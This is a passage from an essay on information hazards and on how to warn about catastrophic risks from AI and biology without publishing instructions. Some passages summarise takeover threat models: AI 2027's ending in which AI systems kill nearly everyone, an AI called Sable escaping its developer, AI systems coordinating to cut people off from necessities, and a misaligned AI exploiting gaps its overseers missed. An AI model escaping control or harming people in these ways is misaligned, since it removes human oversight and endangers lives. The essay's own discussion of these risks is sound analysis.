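In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of the ones in ordinary life. The immune defenses of humans, animals and plants might fail to recognize them, which could let the bacteria spread unchecked. The group also published a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of its members had been working toward mirror life and publicly gave it up. The group asked funders not to support attempts to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, but didn't object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

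Nielsen calls the article important and doesn't object to its publication, even though it looks like exactly what he warns against in his first paradox. The authors explained in detail, under their own names, why a danger that few people had heard of might be catastrophic. Anyone searching for a terrible weapon now has one more idea to consider.

The difference probably lies in who was likely to build the thing. Al-Zawahiri wanted a weapon, so telling him that one was terrible made it more attractive. The people working toward mirror life were curious scientists who didn't want to kill anyone, so a convincing argument gave them a reason to stop. They were also experts who would not have abandoned years of work over a vague remark about danger, so the warning had to be detailed. Malicious readers couldn't do much with that detail soon. The authors thought that creating a mirror bacterium was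 at least a decade away, even for well-equipped laboratories.

The authors have since made their case to other scientists at international meetings, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. Two years is too short to tell whether the warning has worked. If the estimate of a decade was right, nobody would have made a mirror bacterium by now even without the warning. The real test will be whether anyone makes one once it is easy enough for a single laboratory or government to do so while everyone else holds back. By then the warning will have been public for years, and nobody can know in advance who will have read it.

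### The missing comparisons

Nobody knows what would have happened without Einstein's letter in 1939 or the bag of sugar in 1999, so the size of each effect is a guess. The cases are also few, and they are famous because something dramatic followed. Such a list rarely includes warnings that people ignored or secrets that scientists kept. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got an alarming result, destroyed their virus stocks and never published. If the stories are true, they may be the best examples of Nielsen's policy working, but nobody can count such cases.

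The cases are also less reassuring about the future than they seem. These warnings were survivable because would-be bomb makers lacked fissile material, and al-Qaeda lacked a dangerous strain and the skill to use it. A recipe for ruin is by definition cheap and easy to follow, so it would not present such obstacles.

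## How to warn people without publishing instructions

Few people seem to have replied in writing to Nielsen's first paradox. Most online discussion of his essays is about other questions, such as whether research on controlling AI does more harm than good and whether an ASI could make discoveries without running experiments. The strongest objections to withholding evidence come from people who weren't responding to him, but anyone who takes his advice will have to answer them.

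Technology investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, three months before Nielsen's essay. He called the fear that AI will kill everyone unscientific and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asked what would prove it wrong.

The philosopher David Thorstad describes a more frustrating version of the problem in his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, in the post that opens its part on biological risks. He wanted to examine the claim that engineered diseases could end humanity, but had a hard time getting anyone to tell him what the threat was. Senior people in effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on such risks, told him that the details were an information hazard. He suggested that they ask a government health agency, or even the CIA, to assess their concerns independently, and they refused. One of them said they understood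 why he couldn't believe them and could live with that. (Thorstad doesn't name these people, so his readers have to take his word for it too.)

The skeptics have a good case, because outsiders can't find the mistakes in an argument they can't see. In the botulinum case, other laboratories could contradict the original claims only once they had the bacterium. "I can't tell you" is also a convenient answer for someone whose argument is bad. A rule that excuses people from giving their reasons will protect bad arguments along with good ones, and the bad ones may last for years because nobody gets the chance to refute them.

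A footnote in Nielsen's *Which Future?* gives the skeptics some support. It cites Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, on how access to secrets changes people. At first they feel foolish for not having known. Then they think everyone without access is a fool, and eventually they can't learn anything from outsiders. Nielsen suspects that this may be happening at the leading AI companies. It could just as easily happen to a small group who think they know how the world might end.

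Crawford, Adamson and Ladish's guide to handling dangerous biological information discusses the risks of secrecy as well as the risks of sharing. Crying "Info hazard!" without giving a reason can shut down a useful discussion, and people may continue it elsewhere with less care. Someone who withholds the details can still say what kind of harm they have in mind, roughly how much money and skill causing it would take, and who else has seen the evidence. Without any of this, a skeptic has nothing to question and no reason to become more worried.

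### Asking insurers

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) want far more detail than Nielsen would allow. They worry that people who assess AI risks look mainly at harms that have already happened. Their example to follow is an American terrorism insurance program, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack on a specific street corner at a specific date and time.

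They propose doing this regularly for AI. One team would write a detailed story about a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate how often such an event might happen and how much damage it would do. The organization in charge would then publish the story with the estimates.

The calculation itself is simple:

expected yearly loss = λ × ξ

Here λ is the expected number of such events per year and ξ is the average cost of one. An event that happens once a century and costs $200 billion has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. An analyst who never takes part in these exercises has a probability π of thinking of the event anyway, and so will on average underestimate the yearly loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is 25%, the average underestimate is $1.5 billion a year.

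This result is more or less built into the method, because Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates. They acknowledge that those estimates can't be checked against reality without a real catastrophe. They hope that underwriters will be suitably skeptical of frightening stories that someone else wrote. But the forecasters whom Tversky and Kahneman questioned in Istanbul hadn't written their scenarios either, and the added detail still misled them.

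Carpenter and colleagues give information hazards only a few sentences, near the end. They note that malicious people might learn from the exercise, and that an AI system with harmful goals might choose whatever its overseers hadn't imagined. They conclude that some stories should stay private so that such systems don't learn of them. This conflicts with their procedure, in which the organization publishes every story. They also don't say who would decide which stories to withhold.

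They could avoid much of the conflict by separating the estimate of an attack's damage from the estimate of its frequency. To estimate damage, an insurer needs to know what happens after an attack, but hardly anything about how the attackers made their weapon. The terrorism program mainly deals with losses, so it can leave that out. To estimate frequency, however, underwriters have to know how hard an attack is to carry out, which involves the dangerous details. The organization could publish the damage estimate with its reasoning, show the rest to a few vetted underwriters, and publish only their figure for λ. The public could then check the damage estimate but would have to trust the underwriters on λ.

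None of this works well for extinction, because the model assumes that the average loss is finite and insurers have no experience with events that kill everyone.

### Asking the oracle

Nielsen imagines asking an oracle whether a recipe for ruin exists and, separately, whether an ASI could find it. People can use this thought experiment to discuss such recipes without looking for one.

He illustrates this with Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, which features a form of ice that is solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more of itself. One crystal dropped in the sea would freeze the oceans. A common reply is that if such ice were possible, it would already have formed by chance, given how many water molecules there are and how long they have been moving. Nielsen finds this only partly reassuring. It shows that the ice is unlikely to form by accident in the next thousand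 years, but it is little evidence about whether someone could design it. A fairly simple arrangement of molecules could still be far too unlikely ever to have occurred by chance.

The example also counters the objection that destroying the world must take a huge amount of energy. The ice would only rearrange water into another form with similar energy, and each crystal would cause more to form. Something a little like this happened about 2.4 billion years ago, when some bacteria evolved a new kind of photosynthesis and filled the air with oxygen, which very likely poisoned many other forms of life.

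Readers can check this reasoning, and nobody can use it to hurt anyone. But it only removes some bad reasons for thinking that recipes for ruin are impossible. Intuition isn't much help either in judging whether they are possible. Nielsen once asked on Twitter what would happen if someone fired a single electron at the Earth with absurdly high energy, and even people with relevant physics expertise disagreed.

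Past accidents are safer to publish as evidence than newly invented ways to cause harm. The designers of Castle Bravo expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one of the bomb's ingredients would behave. The accident shows that excellent scientists can miss a destructive possibility in something they are building themselves, though not that any such possibility would be cheap to carry out.

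After the two questions about the recipe come two about people. Nielsen says we have to hope that no recipe exists, that ASI can't find it if it does, that safeguards keep people from getting it, or that nobody who gets it is willing and able to use it. He strongly doubts all four. Written as probabilities, the risk is

P(ruin) = P(recipe exists) × P(ASI finds it) × P(safeguards fail) × P(someone uses it),

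where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. If the first is 10% and the others are 50% each, the risk is 1.25%. These numbers are invented, but a skeptic who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller can now say which of them is wrong. Someone who puts the first at 0.1% disagrees about physics, and no amount of argument about AI will help.

### Discoveries that are safe to publish

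Discoveries in harmless fields can help show what an ASI could find. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, held roughly that if you can reverse a function made of polynomials close to every point, you can reverse it everywhere with another such function. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao examines a counterexample that people found with the AI model Fable. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions. Tao notes that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

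Like the counterexample, a recipe for ruin would be short and easy to follow, and generations of clever people would have missed it. The counterexample shows that AI can find such things, and its discoverers could publish every detail because a false conjecture in algebra doesn't endanger anyone. It also partly answers Andreessen, because "AI will find short solutions that experts have overlooked" is a testable hypothesis that has passed a hard test.

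Mathematics is an easy case, though, because it doesn't require experiments. Nielsen notes that even a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power wouldn't tell you how the human body works, since that depends on accidents of evolution that someone has to observe. He expects ASI to do best where people already have very accurate theories. The Jacobian result is therefore better evidence about what AI might find in physics or computing than in biology, where many of the worst fears lie. It isn't evidence either way about whether a recipe exists.

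### Stories with a gap in them

Published scenarios are the usual answer to the complaint that people who worry about AI never say how things would go wrong. *AI 2027*, which a former OpenAI researcher and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In one of its two endings, the systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that made it, though they don't expect the details to come true.

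Neither work would help a reader make a weapon, because both describe who does what and why but leave out the technical method. A skeptic who doubts that the weapon is possible may feel that the method is exactly what needed to be shown. The omission doesn't matter much to readers who doubt something else, such as whether a company would ignore warning signs or whether an AI would have any reason to attack.

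Writers can also choose a scenario that doesn't need a new weapon. One reader of Nielsen's 2025 essay suggested that AI systems could come to run robots and infrastructure much like today's, then act together to cut people off from what they need to live. A writer could describe this in detail because nobody could carry it out without first controlling the machines.

Every added detail makes a story less probable, so no scenario gives a good estimate of the risk. But the near-term parts of a scenario can still be useful. *AI 2027* includes forecasts of how fast AI will speed up AI research, and readers can compare these with what happens. If the forecasts turn out to be right, readers have reason to trust *AI 2027* more on AI progress, but not necessarily on how the story ends.

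In his 2025 talk, Nielsen imagined a member of a doomsday cult asking an ASI to design a terrible virus. He then went through the replies a skeptic might give, such as that developers will train the system to refuse, that the virus may be biologically impossible, or that hardly anyone wants to end the world. He thought the best reply was that society would respond in other ways, such as controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for genetic material. He said the scenario wasn't meant to convince anyone, but it gives skeptics specific claims to argue about. Most of these claims are about institutions and people, which are much safer to discuss in detail than viruses.

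### Leaving out what anyone can look up

When Nielsen cut the section on viruses from *Which Future?*, he told readers what it had been for. It was a second example, after Castle Bravo, of people stumbling on a destructive possibility. It also showed how several moderately worrying discoveries can combine into something much worse, a pattern he said the history of nuclear weapons could also illustrate. Readers lost some evidence, but they know what it was meant to support and where to find a less dangerous example.

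Leaving out information can help even when it is public, because collecting scattered facts is a large part of an attacker's work. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer, in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting all the information from a single question and hunting for the pieces yourself. He was talking about chatbots, but an essay that gathers the worst examples in one place also saves its readers the search.

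By the same reasoning, such omissions will become less useful. If a chatbot can put the missing section together in a minute, Nielsen's cut protects very little. He makes a similar point about Evo 2, an AI model of genetic sequences. Its developers left every virus that infects humans or other complex organisms out of its training data, so the model is bad at producing such viruses. But they also released the model and its training code, so anyone can train it further on the missing viruses. Nielsen says this "isn't a serious approach to safety". His own cut is easier to defend, because the essay lost little by it and he never relied on it to stop a determined person.

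### Telling someone who can check

A person with dangerous evidence can also show it privately to someone who can judge it. Anthropic and OpenAI did something like this in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, then published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on December 5, without naming the algorithms or revealing their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies also decided to switch to those standards earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027.

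*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. It also reports that three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch.

This gave outsiders a good reason to believe something they couldn't check. Suppose you think such a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and a competent checker would confirm it 95% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were false. After a confirmation, you should be about 84% confident. The vague warning in the earlier example raised the same 10% only to about 11%. But the checker has to be hard to fool and willing to say no. Confirmation from a checker that confirmed 20% of false claims would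 raise your confidence only to about 35%. The British agency got its briefing from the US government, so its confirmation isn't fully independent, but it is still much more than Thorstad's contacts were willing to seek.

It helps enormously that a replacement exists. "Switch to the new standards" is advice that people can follow without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. The companies therefore need to keep their methods secret only until everyone important has switched. (The switch won't protect old messages that someone has already copied and stored.)

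Even so, anyone with a capable model now knows from the announcement that there is a weakness to find, and that two companies found weaknesses independently. The reassurances also narrow the search. By saying that the newer standards are safe, the companies let attackers know they needn't spend time on them, but they could hardly have left this out, since people need to know which standards to switch to. The Financial Times narrowed the search further by reporting, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026), that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance uses.

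A recipe for ruin would be much harder to handle this way. If it exploited a weakness in the human immune system, people couldn't fix that weakness by the first half of 2027. If it used an ordinary material, a government might want to restrict that material, but suddenly banning it would reveal which material mattered. The recipe might also have to stay secret forever. And the government that checked it might decide to use it, much as Roosevelt's government responded to a private warning about an atomic bomb by building one.

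Cryptographers can also prove they have broken a code without explaining how. Someone sends them an encrypted message, and they send back the decrypted text. This would reveal which algorithm they had broken, but not the method. Nielsen mentions a similar idea for nuclear inspections, a physical zero-knowledge proof, which could let an inspector confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design. That works because the warhead already exists. With a recipe for ruin, the inspector would have to judge the instructions without anyone trying them.
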